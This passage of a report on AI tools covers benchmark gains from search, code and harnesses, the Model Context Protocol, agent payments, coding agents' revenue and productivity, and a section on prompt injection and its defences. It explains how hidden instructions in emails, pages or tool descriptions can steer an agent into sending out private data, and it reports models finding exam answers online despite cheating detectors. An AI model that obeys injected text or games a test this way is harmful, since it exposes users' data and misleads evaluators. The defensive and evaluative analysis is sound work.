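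The other argument, about length, is more useful in practice. To check ten million numbers one by one in words, a model would have to write at least ten million tokens. A Python loop that does the same thing takes a few dozen tokens. Whatever the limit on the length of a model's text, some problems will fit within it only if the model can run code.

Lin and Xu also tested their model on 512 very hard competition problems, with 256 attempts at each, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model with Python solved about 79 problems (15.4% of the total) that the model without it could not, and failed on about 9 (1.8%) that the other solved. Even on the problems that depended most on abstract insight, the model with Python was about 9 points ahead. It sometimes used code to test a guess before trying to prove it.

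The comparison may somewhat overstate the benefit of Python. Lin and Xu label the model without tools as Qwen3-8B, which suggests that it had not gone through the extra reinforcement learning, so some of the gain could come from that training. Success in any of 256 attempts also shows what a model is capable of, while most users want a model that is right the first time.

Tools help with facts for a different reason. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, showed that the number of unrelated facts a model can memorise is limited by its size. If a model has P parameters and each holds b bits, there are at most 2^(bP) different versions of it. Each possible set of facts needs a different version. For N people with several attributes each, this gives

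P ≥ (N/b) × Σ log₂ Vₐ

where Vₐ is the number of possible values of attribute a, and the sum runs over the attributes.

In their experiments, Houliston and colleagues gave each invented person one of 7 birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. Specifying all four facts takes about 31 bits. The paper cites evidence that language models store around 2 bits per parameter, so a model would need about 16 parameters per person, or 4 per fact. The small models they trained to memorise the facts needed about 8 parameters per fact.

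A model that can query a database doesn't need more parameters to answer questions about more people. It only has to copy the name into a query and copy the result into its answer, and Houliston and colleagues prove that a network of fixed size can do this for any number of names. *T1* (2025) gives a similar proof for checking addition, in which a model with a suitable tool doesn't have to memorise sums.

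In the experiments, models with access to a database mostly memorised the facts anyway when there were fewer than about 1,000 to learn, and did badly when given a new database. With more facts, they learned to write queries that worked on databases they had never seen. Teaching larger, already trained models to look things up worked better than training new facts into them, and did less damage to their other abilities. The proof assumes that the database is correct and always available.

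### Current models with and without tools

Tests of small models on specially chosen tasks may exaggerate the benefit of tools. For current models, the most convenient comparison is Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions at the edge of human knowledge, because developers often publish scores with and without tools in a model's system card, a document that describes its abilities and risks.

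Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's results. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported a larger gain for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, from 42.7% to 60.0%, as quoted in LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools*. With tools, Mythos Preview made about 18% fewer errors and DeepSeek's model about 30% fewer.

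The tools also reduced the gap between the two models from 14.1 points to 4.7. This fits the earlier finding that a connection can partly make up for a weaker model, but two models are too few to establish a pattern, and the companies may have provided different tools. DeepSeek did not say which tools it used. Anthropic's setup included web search and code, but it also summarised the model's work every 50,000 tokens and allowed up to 3 million tokens in total. Some of the gain may therefore have come from letting the model work for longer.

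A score with tools is harder to interpret when there is no score without them. The results table in OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores with tools of 57.2% for Astra and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The table has no scores without tools, so we can't tell whether Astra scored lower because it had less knowledge or because it made worse use of its searches.

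### One model on two harnesses

Even without search or code, the software around a model, called a harness, can greatly affect its performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games whose rules and goal the player has to work out. The score depends on how few moves a model needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a best score of 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter.

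The harnesses differ in how they handle memory. The standard one lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarizes long histories. The two best scores came from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 98.6% on the Provider Adapter. At the low setting, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%.

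OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the original harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the history became too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

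OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, which may explain why they do so badly without it. This is the best evidence here that a model can depend on the software it trained with, although it concerns memory rather than an outside tool. OpenAI, however, has an interest in a harness that suits its own models. ARC Prize considers the standard harness the fair way to compare models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter a test of how well a model works with the features its developer built for it. It now publishes both scores.

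Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. OpenAI's announcement put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a footnote about Astra's harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the lower score came from the standard harness, and admits that TNW had repeated the comparison. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%.

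The Provider Adapter was the better harness and also the cheaper one. At the maximum setting, the test cost about $17,300 with it and $26,100 with the standard harness, so a customer who wants the games played well has no reason to choose the standard one.

ARC Prize also tested Astra with the ability to run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and moving patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats results from this setup as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the people who tested the games had no code interpreter.

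### When tools add little or do harm

Many tool requests may be unnecessary. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* compares two models on three sets of mathematics problems. GPT-OSS-120B used tools on 99.7% of the problems and MiniMax-M2.7 on 66.4%, yet their scores on each set were within about a point of each other. Because the models differ, MiniMax might have scored higher with more tool use, but it did well without tools on about a third of the problems.

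Developers sometimes encourage models to overuse tools. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of inefficient tool use, includes instructions that tell a model to use Python for any mathematics and to verify every calculation before answering. Taken literally, these instructions require the model to run code even for simple addition. Rewards can also encourage overuse. *Feedback-Driven Tool-Use Improvements in Large Language Models via Automated Build Environments* (2025) found that rewarding a model only for completing tasks led it to overuse tools and make less precise requests, while rewarding only precision led it to leave tasks unfinished.

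A bad request can also harm later work, because the request and its result stay in the text the model is reading. *PruneTIR* is designed to limit this damage by removing failed requests while the model works, without retraining it.

Training a model to use tools can have side effects. Toolformer could call a translation system, but it scored 3.7% on questions in Arabic, compared with 8.2% for GPT-J, the model it was built on. Schick and colleagues attributed such losses mainly to the additional web text used in training, which seems to have weakened the model in some languages.

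### Searches that find the exam answers

Search makes models harder to test, because they may find the answers online. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on Humanity's Last Exam, it blocked websites known to discuss the questions. It also had Claude Opus 4.6 check the transcripts for signs of cheating. Anthropic marked an answer wrong if it confirmed that Mythos Preview had found the answer in such a source.

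These checks can miss cheating. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected its system card for Opus 4.6 after a better detector found three more cases. The score with tools fell from 53.1% to 53.0%. The small change is reassuring, but it reflects only the cases the detector caught. AI Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* still lists the old score of 53.1%.

Switching search off doesn't completely solve the problem, because the model's training text may also have contained the answers. This contamination is harder to detect, since the transcript contains no visit to a suspicious website. If it raises the model's no-tools score, the benefit of tools looks smaller than it is.

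Outside an exam, a model that finds a published answer has usually done what its user wanted. But whether the model worked out the answer itself matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how it will handle a question nobody has answered.

### Does a tool raise ability or reveal it?

Training a model to use tools can improve its performance even when the tools are unavailable. With its tools disabled, Toolformer still got 14.8% of the arithmetic problems right, compared with 9.6% for a version of GPT-J trained on the same web text without tool requests. Schick and colleagues suspected that seeing many calculations with their results had improved the model's arithmetic.

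The Provider Adapter gave Astra no outside facts and no calculator, so Astra's higher score seems to reflect an ability it already had but did not show in the standard harness. A player that needs special software to remember a plan is arguably a worse player, since remembering a plan is part of being good at a game. This matters more for ranking models than for predicting what they will do, because a customer can use the better software anyway.

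This also makes safety testing harder. A developer may test a model with a plain harness, find that it can't do something dangerous, and release it. A customer can then attach better memory or a code interpreter without changing the model. To learn what a model could do after release, testers therefore need to try it with tools at least as good as those its users are likely to have.

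## The Model Context Protocol: a common standard for connecting AI to services

The researchers in these experiments connected each model to its tools themselves. A company that wants an AI application to read its invoices, calendars and customer records needs many more connections, and until late 2024 programmers usually wrote each one for a single application. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a set of public rules that lets any AI application use any service, as long as both follow the rules. Anthropic published it on 25 November 2024 and argued in the announcement, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, that isolation from data was limiting even the most sophisticated models.

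### From 1,000 connectors to 110

AI Central's *MCP* gives the example of ten AI applications and a hundred tools. Without a shared standard, connecting every application to every tool takes 10 × 100 = 1,000 connectors. With a shared standard, each application and each tool needs only one piece of software that implements it, for a total of 10 + 100 = 110. In general, N applications and M tools need N × M connectors without a standard and N + M with one.

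MCP saves more work as more applications adopt it. To reach 100 services, a single application needs 100 connectors without the standard and 101 pieces of software with it, so Anthropic would have saved no work as the only user of MCP. Two applications would need 200 connectors without the standard and 102 pieces of software with it. Anthropic therefore had a practical reason to share the standard with its rivals.

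The figure of 1,000 is an upper limit, since few people want to connect every application to every service. Many services already had an API, a set of commands that other programs can use to control them. In late 2025, Zuplo (2026), which sells API management software, surveyed people who work with MCP and found that 58% of those building with it were wrapping an existing API. For them, MCP is mainly a standard way to describe commands to a model.

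### One request from start to finish

MCP involves three kinds of software. The host is the AI application, such as a chatbot or a programming agent. The server is a program that offers a service's data or commands to AI applications and may run on the user's computer or on the internet. The client is a component inside the host that connects to one server. In an example from the MCP documentation, the host is Visual Studio Code, a program for writing software. It creates one client when it connects to Sentry, a service that tracks errors, and another when it connects to the user's files.

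Suppose a user asks her assistant to add "order the birthday cake", due on Friday, to her list in an online task planner. The client has already fetched a list of tools from the planner's server, with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. The host has added this list to the text the model reads. The model writes a request that names the tool for creating tasks and fills in the title and date, as it would write a query for a search engine.

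The host manages permissions (AI Engineer, *Model Context Protocol*), so it checks whether the user has allowed this tool and may ask her to confirm. The client then sends the request to the server, which checks that it has permission to use her account and creates the task through the planner's API. The confirmation returns by the same route, and the model tells her that the cake is on Friday's list.

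Since November 2026, servers connected to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, have been able to pause a request and ask the user to confirm it, for example before spending money or deleting data, according to Diario TI's *Los servidores MCP ya pueden entregar a Claude instrucciones de uso propias*.

Each extra connection adds a little to the text a model has to read, because it comes with tool descriptions. With 50 servers offering 20 tools each, a model would have to read a thousand descriptions before starting work. Anthropic's solution is to load a description only when the model needs it. The company claims that this can save more than 85% of the text in setups with several servers. If so, users have much less reason to disconnect services they rarely need.

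### How rivals came to share a standard

A standard is useless if no services support it, so Anthropic wrote the first servers itself, for popular services including Google Drive, Slack and GitHub. OpenAI announced support in March 2025, and Google followed in April, according to press reports listed in Wikipedia's *Model Context Protocol*. Microsoft added MCP to its Copilot assistant and announced support in Windows 11.

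At first, Claude could use only MCP servers running on the user's computer. In May 2025 it gained access to servers on the internet, so users could link an account without installing anything. The Decoder's *Claude gets research upgrade and new app integrations* lists the payment companies PayPal and Square among the first services to offer such servers.

In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund under the Linux Foundation, which is a non-profit that looks after widely used free software. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and others. Anthropic promised in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) that MCP would remain neutral. Rivals that build products on MCP need a promise like this because an owner could change the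 rules to suit itself.

Anthropic has given up ownership of MCP but still has more influence than an ordinary member, because the transfer left the existing maintainers in charge. One of the two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra, is an Anthropic engineer who helped invent MCP. Zuplo reports that Anthropic hired the other, Den Delimarsky, from Microsoft. Rivals also contribute. For example, a Google employee co-wrote *Exploring File Uploads and Downloads in MCP* (Delimarsky and St. Charles, 2026), which proposes a common way to move files.

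### What the counts measure

The figure MCP's supporters quote most often is downloads of its software development kits (SDKs), the packages programmers use to build clients and servers. In *Two Years of MCP Builders*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) reported more than 700 million downloads in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million a month a year earlier.

The number of downloads differs from the number of users or connections, because a company that tests its software automatically may download the same package hundreds of times a day. The totals also vary by source. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads at over 400 million, while the maintainers, on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, put them at close to 500 million. Downloads have grown so much that MCP's use has almost certainly risen a great deal, but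 probably not by exactly the same factor.

Server counts have a similar problem. Anthropic reported more than 10,000 active public servers in December 2025. By November 2026 it claimed more than 10,000 connectors for Claude alone, but Diario TI notes that nobody has independently verified that figure. Many of them may have hardly any users.

The number of requests models make is a better measure of use. In the first quarter of 2026, Claude made more than 1.2 billion tool requests a month through MCP-compatible connectors, according to ITmedia's *MCPは「AIとツールをつなぐ」で止まらない 共同開発者が語ったこれまでとこれから*, a report on a talk by Soria Parra. This figure still doesn't measure how much useful work was done, because an agent can make dozens of requests for one job.

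### What each side gains

AI developers gain a more useful product from each connection, and the gain grows as their models improve. Soria Parra said in the same talk that when MCP came out, models couldn't do long jobs without a person, so people could build little more than demonstrations with it. An agent that can do an accountant's work needs access to the accountant's spreadsheets and internal systems.

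Another reason for OpenAI and Google to adopt a competitor's standard was that building one kind of client let them reach every existing MCP server. AI Central also points out that MCP was free to use, and that adopting it cancelled any advantage Anthropic might have gained from the standard.

Companies adopt MCP partly for fear of being left out. If only one of two restaurant-booking websites has an MCP server, an agent asked to find a table for four on Saturday will book through that one. The other site loses the booking, even though the user never compared the two. It will probably build a server too, after which neither site has an advantage, but either would lose bookings by disconnecting. Firms that employ Hanson's emulated lawyers face the same pressure once their rivals have installed the link to a legal database.

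Each application or service that adopts the protocol also makes it more valuable to the others, which economists call a network effect. When an eleventh AI application joins the ten in the example, its developer writes one client and gets access to 100 services. Each of those services gains a new group of possible customers without doing any work. The effect weakens as the directory fills up, because the hundredth booking site adds little for users and has to compete with 99 others to be chosen by the agent. The AI developer, who decides which services to list and how the model chooses among them, may then have much the same power over them as a search engine has over websites.

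How much a service gains from connecting depends on how it earns money. A site that charges restaurants for each booking earns the same fee whether a person or an agent makes it. A site that relies on advertising loses income if agents collect its information and people stop visiting. Anthropic has offered services a way to regain some direct contact with users. Help Net Security's *Claude expands tool connections using MCP* (2026) describes an extension to MCP that lets a service show its own interactive page inside the conversation. Another extension lets servers supply "skills", instructions that teach Claude how to use the service well. Skills help the user but also give the service some influence over the model.

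### Agents that pay, and firms that refuse them

An agent that can find a pair of shoes but can't buy them leaves the purchase to the user. Ordinary online payment assumes that a person places the order, so a merchant who receives one from an agent needs evidence that the customer agreed and a rule for who bears the loss if the agent orders the wrong size.

Several companies published standards for payments by AI agents in 2025. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the user digitally signs a mandate, which can approve one particular basket or set limits for the agent's later shopping. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, gives the merchant a payment token that works only for that merchant and up to a set amount, so the agent doesn't have to hand over the user's card number. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase published x402, which lets a website answer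 a request with a price. The agent then pays in digital currency and sends the request again. x402 suits very small payments and agents that hold their own funds.

Stein (2026) reports in *How are AI agents used?* that the number of public MCP servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. These figures don't show how many purchases were made through the servers. Stein also found a trend towards tools for cryptocurrency payments, which worries regulators because such payments are harder to reverse than card payments. A merchant may like a payment that the buyer can't reverse, but the user then pays for the agent's mistakes.

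Other firms would rather keep agents out or charge for access. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 to stop the agent in its Comet browser from shopping on Amazon's site, and accused Perplexity of disguising the agent as an ordinary browser. Perplexity replied that a customer's agent should have the same rights as the customer. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, introduced a system in July 2025 that lets site owners charge AI companies for each page their programs collect. Cloudflare also supports the foundation that now owns MCP, and it can earn money both from helping agents connect to sites and from helping sites charge them.

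Amazon can refuse agents because customers will visit its site anyway, but a small shop probably can't rely on that. Refusal is also hard to enforce, because an agent without an official connection can often open the website in a browser and click the buttons as a person would.

### From reading to acting

Merlin Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to measure what tools allow AI agents to do. He collected public MCP servers from GitHub and the Smithery registry. After removing duplicates, projects that no user had starred, and projects that weren't MCP servers, he had 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

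An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then sorted the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending an email. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

Of the published tools, 36% could act and 51% could only read. But among the 3,854 servers for which Stein had download figures, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over the 16 months. For servers published by registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%. Much of the increase came from general-purpose tools that let an agent control a web browser or a whole computer.

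The trend is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain. Stein counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has nine tools that act and one that reads, each download adds nine to the total for acting, even if the user only reads. A few popular browser servers with many tools could therefore have a large effect on the totals. Download counts also exclude servers that run on the internet, and they over-represent programmers. Servers mainly for software and other IT work accounted for 90% of downloads.

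Most of the action tools were for medium-stakes work, such as managing computer systems, though finance had more high-stakes tools than expected from the general pattern. The shift from reading to acting has gone furthest in software, where mistakes are often easy to find and undo.

Agents are also making more of their own connections. The share of new servers with signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein could detect only AI help that was labeled in the project's files, so the true share may be higher. When an agent can write a server, the 110 pieces of software in the example take much less work to produce, and programmers' time no longer limits how many services people connect.

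### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an agent mistakes text it reads for instructions. This works because a language model reads its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. A sentence in an email or on a web page may be enough, so the attacker doesn't have to break into anything.

To steal information this way, an attacker needs an agent that has access to private data, reads text the attacker can influence, and can send data out. An agent with only the first two may follow the attacker's instructions, but it can't send the attacker the data.

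A useful assistant needs the same three things. To answer a supplier's question about a late payment, an agent reads the supplier's email, looks up the invoice in the firm's private accounts and sends a reply. A thief would have the agent take the same steps with a different question and a different invoice. Suppose a firm's agent has three sources of private data, four sources of outside text and two ways to send messages. It can combine one of each in 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 ways. Adding a third way to send messages raises the number to 36, which lets the agent do more kinds of job but also gives an attacker more routes to try.

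An email account has all three by itself, since it holds private messages, receives text from strangers and can send messages. A web browser logged in to the user's accounts has much the same combination. So a single connection may be enough to expose a user, and the shift to general-purpose tools makes this more likely.

MCP also creates some security risks. The model reads each server's tool descriptions, so a dishonest server could hide instructions in them. Under MCP's rules, hosts should treat descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a server the host has verified. Skills add to the risk because their purpose is to instruct the model, and Diario TI points out that Anthropic's announcement did not explain how they are reviewed. Using a separate client for each server keeps the servers from reading each other's messages, but it does not solve the problem, because the model may still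 read the results from all of them in the same conversation.

### Defences and their costs

The surest defence against theft is to remove one of the three things the attacker needs. A firm can use one agent to read the web and another, with no access to outside text, to work on its accounts, but then neither can answer the supplier's email. The firm could also let the agent send messages only to approved addresses, which would suit a payroll department but not a sales team that writes to new people every day.

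Asking a person to approve each outgoing message keeps all three abilities, but like any approval step, it is slow, and people check less as they come to trust the agent. The host also needs its own approval step, because a dishonest server will not ask for confirmation before it does something harmful.

Developers can train models to ignore suspicious instructions, or add a filter that looks for them. These measures take little of the user's time, but they are never certain to work. A filter that stops 99% of attacks still lets through about ten in every thousand, and an attacker can send a thousand emails very cheaply. A stricter filter would stop more attacks but also block more honest messages. Developers can also have the agent fix its plan before it reads any outside text, so that the text can't add new steps. That works for summarising a report, but not when the user asks the agent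 to do whatever her colleague's email requests.

Limited permissions reduce the damage when other defences fail. An agent that only needs to read a calendar should not be able to delete it. But setting narrow permissions for every service takes work, and many people skip it. In Zuplo's survey, a quarter of MCP servers had no authentication at all, so they did not check who was using them. Half of the respondents named security and access control as their main challenge, and 38% said that security concerns were holding back adoption. Zuplo sells products in this area, but its respondents had no obvious reason to make their own security sound worse than it was.

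The July 2026 version of MCP works better with the login systems that large firms already use, and an administrator can now approve a server once for all staff. This makes access easier to control, but one careless approval could expose everyone on staff. It also makes connecting effortless, because an employee may find an agent already linked to her files when she first logs in.

### Identification and accountability

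Shared standards could also help people deal with agents they don't control. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that making each agent behave well will not be enough, just as road safety requires traffic lights as well as driving lessons. They propose "agent infrastructure", meaning shared systems outside the agents that would identify them, govern their interactions with others, and detect and repair harm.

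Chan and colleagues' main proposals include identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a person or company that the law recognises. A number plate does this for a car. Most people who see it can't tell who owns the car, but the police can find out after an accident. An agent's identity could stay private in the same way. They also suggest certificates that state which tools an agent can use and how much it may do without approval. Websites could give agents a separate way to connect, and services could offer a way to undo an agent's mistakes.

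These systems could encourage safer agents without anyone controlling every developer. Web browsers warn people about sites that lack a secure connection, which gives site owners a strong reason to add one. In the same way, merchants could refuse to deal with agents that lack a certificate.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that some of these systems work only if many people adopt them. An ID is useless if nobody recognises it, while a firm can benefit from an undo system even if no other firm has one. MCP's history suggests developers will adopt a shared standard quickly when it saves them work. Developers gain less from giving their agents IDs, because most of the benefit goes to the people those agents deal with. IDs will probably spread fastest through payments, since merchants can refuse orders from unknown agents and developers want their agents' orders to go through.

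Identification also does little against prompt injection. An agent that obeys a thief's email still carries its owner's valid ID, so the records would point to the victim. Undoing the agent's action could reverse a change to a database, but it couldn't take back information the thief has already read. And a criminal who runs his own agent can leave out the ID and use a browser, unless websites start turning away visitors who can't show that they are human or name the person responsible for them. That would make agents more accountable, but it would also reduce everyone else's freedom to use the web anonymously.

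## Coding agents, revenue and AI research

Most of the MCP servers people downloaded in Stein's study were for software work, and programming is also where connected AI has earned the most money. Sales of coding agents, which are AI agents that write and change software, can help pay for better models. Coding agents can also do part of the work of building those models, because that work is largely writing software.

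### What a coding agent can reach

The first AI programming tools completed lines of code as a programmer typed. Agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor start from a description of a task and can produce a complete pull request, as *Agentic Much?* (2026) explains. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a software project that other people can review before adding them to the project.

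Suppose an online shop is giving some customers the same discount twice. An agent with access to the shop's files searches them and finds two places that apply the discount. It then runs the project's tests, which are short programs that check whether the code produces the right results. It does this through the command line, where programmers type commands to run programs. None of the tests covers this case, so the agent writes a new one, which fails and confirms the bug. The agent deletes one of the two discounts and runs all the tests again. The new test passes, but an older one for gift vouchers now fails, so the agent looks up the voucher system's documentation on the web and corrects its change. It saves the work in the repository, which stores the project's code and history, and opens a pull request. A programmer asks for a clearer function name, the agent changes it, and she merges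 the result.

In the summer of 2026, people using Claude Code opened about 71,000 public pull requests on an average weekday and only 11% fewer at weekends, according to Amplifying's *Coding Agents Index*.

The command line is the most powerful of these connections because it lets the agent do nearly anything the programmer could do by typing, including deleting files and sending passwords to strangers. If the agent also reads the web, a thief could use prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page to make the agent send them private data. Programmers accept this risk partly because an agent that asks permission before every command is slow.

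Programming suited agents earlier than most office work did because a computer can check much of the result. Tests let an agent find and correct its own mistakes, and they give developers a score to use in reinforcement learning. The repository also keeps earlier versions, so a team can undo a bad change to the code, whereas nobody can take back a letter sent to a client. But tests catch only the problems someone thought to test for, and code that passes a weak test can still fail in real use.

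AI developers also knew these customers well, because they employ programmers themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code from a chatbot to using agents that sometimes wrote entire files. Engineers who use their company's product all day soon find its faults, but an AI company wouldn't get this help from its own staff on a product for plumbers.

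Coding accounted for $4.0 billion of the $7.3 billion that company departments spent on AI in 2025, up from $550 million spent on coding in 2024. SaaStr's *So why are we talking so much about Cursor, Claude Code, etc?* attributes these figures to the investment firm Menlo Ventures. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, but another investor, a16z, also ranked coding as the largest business use of AI, by nearly a factor of ten.

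### What the agents earned

Most published figures for these products are run rates, which project revenue from a recent short period over a whole year, so a company can report a run rate of $2.5 billion long before it has earned that much. The figures also vary in reliability. Willison quotes Anthropic's own number for Claude Code, while Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Code revenue doubled since Jan. 1* and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) report what Anthropic said about its total. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Nears $20 Billion Revenue Run Rate Amid Pentagon Feud* (2026) relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. Sacra's *Claude Code as Distribution Wedge* gives outside estimates for rival products, and FutureSearch relays a later estimate from Menlo.

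| Date (2026) | Product or company | Run rate | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Codex | $1 billion | Outside estimate, Sacra |
| Early in the year | Cursor | $2 billion | Outside estimate, Sacra |
| February | Claude Code | over $2.5 billion | Anthropic, quoted by Willison |
| February | All of Anthropic | $14 billion | Anthropic, in Constellation Research |
| March | All of Anthropic | over $19 billion | Unnamed people, in Bloomberg |
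| May | All of Anthropic | $47 billion | Anthropic, in The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| November | Claude Code and Codex together | $24 billion | Menlo Ventures, in FutureSearch |

In February, then, Claude Code brought in about 18% of Anthropic's revenue, nine months after its public release. Anthropic has not published a comparable figure since. The prospectus it filed in October 2026 for its stock-market listing gives no revenue for individual products.

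Anthropic's run rates for the whole company look sound when checked against its prospectus. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* adds that $11.56 billion of this came in the second quarter. Four such quarters would make $46 billion, close to the $47 billion run rate that Anthropic claimed in May. Nobody outside the companies can check the $24 billion for the two coding agents in the same way.

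Anthropic charges most customers by how much they use its models. A question to a chatbot produces one answer, but an agent fixing the discount bug may read dozens of files and call the model again after every test. Connections can therefore raise revenue without new customers. The prospectus puts net revenue retention at about 900%, which means that customers who were already paying a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. Better models must explain some of that increase, and the published figures don't separate their effect from that of connections.

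### More pull requests at one company

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told each of its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company put no limit on their use of AI tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by the company's 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

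The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of the increase was due to AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, and subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. This removes the effect of anything that affected everyone, such as pressure from management, but it can't rule out that some developers began to work differently in the same month they took up AI.

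The main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came later, as they used it more. Two methods that compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI gave increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. Their argument is reasonable, but the size of the effect remains quite uncertain.

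Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to reach the target, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. They also worked only about one extra day a month. The gain was about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and 12% in older ones, though the 12% was not distinguishable from zero. A bank that runs on 30-year-old software would probably gain less than this company did.

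The extra work fell on code reviewers, who each had to handle about twice as many pull requests. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI system rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that people commented on fell from 39% to 21%, and people more often approved pull requests without comment. This fits Gwern's prediction that people will weaken approval steps as AI gets faster.

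So far the company seems to have avoided bad consequences, since developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before. But that share reflects only problems that someone noticed, and a security flaw may go unnoticed for years. If an attacker eventually finds one, the company's customers will suffer much of the harm.

### More code than finished software

A merged pull request is not yet a product that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website that hosts code, and matched users of AI tools with similar developers who did not use them. It counted commits, the changes that a developer saves to a project. Tools that complete lines of code raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

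The gains shrank at each step towards a finished product. With all three kinds of tool, developers started 50% more projects and published 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan's summary. For interactive agents alone, IT Brew reports 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases. App stores received moderately more new apps, but Demirer and colleagues found no increase in total use.

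They blame human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how well one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, extra AI effort would be useless without extra human effort. In the formula economists usually use, with equal weights for simplicity, a value of 0.25 gives

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is AI effort and H is human effort. If both start at 1, output is 1. Raising A by 180% increases output by 24%, and even unlimited AI effort would increase it by only 26%. Amdahl's law is the same formula with 1 in place of 3, and would let output double. The equal weights are arbitrary, so the example shows only how severe such a bottleneck can be.

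Quartz (2026) notes that the study by Demirer and colleagues covers public projects but not companies' internal software, and that agents that work alone became widely available only in mid-2025. Some of the extra code may therefore appear in later releases. The study by He partly fills the gap on internal software, because it covers a company with private code whose developers also made large gains. But it follows code only until a pull request is merged, and Demirer and colleagues found the largest losses after that stage.

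### Why firms keep paying

A firm can profit from a coding agent even if much of its code is useless. By April 2026, He's company was spending $856 a month on Claude Code for each developer. If a developer costs $15,000 a month (an invented figure), the agent has to make her only about 6% more useful to pay for itself. Even the lowest of He's estimates is more than twice that. But the calculation leaves out the time colleagues spend on review, and it is getting less favourable. Nine months earlier, the company spent $42 a month per developer, and its spending on Claude Code per pull request rose more than tenfold over those nine months.

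Managers can also count pull requests immediately, whereas the value of a new feature may take a year to show up in sales. A manager who announces a target for AI use will want to report success, and some employers have enforced such targets. He and colleagues mention that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools, which left its other engineers with little choice about whether to connect the AI tools.

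Many executives expect the benefits to come later. Nine in ten reported no effect so far in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% on average over the next three years. There is some precedent for a delay, since companies that bought computers between the 1970s and the 1990s became more productive only when they also reorganised their work and trained their staff. But it is hard to tell whether a firm's benefits are delayed or will never come.

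The AI developer earns money in both cases, because it charges for the use of its models, not for software that people download. Its revenue therefore depends on activity, which has grown much faster than finished output. Customers who see no return will eventually cut their spending, but until then it can finance a lot of AI development.

### From sales to better models

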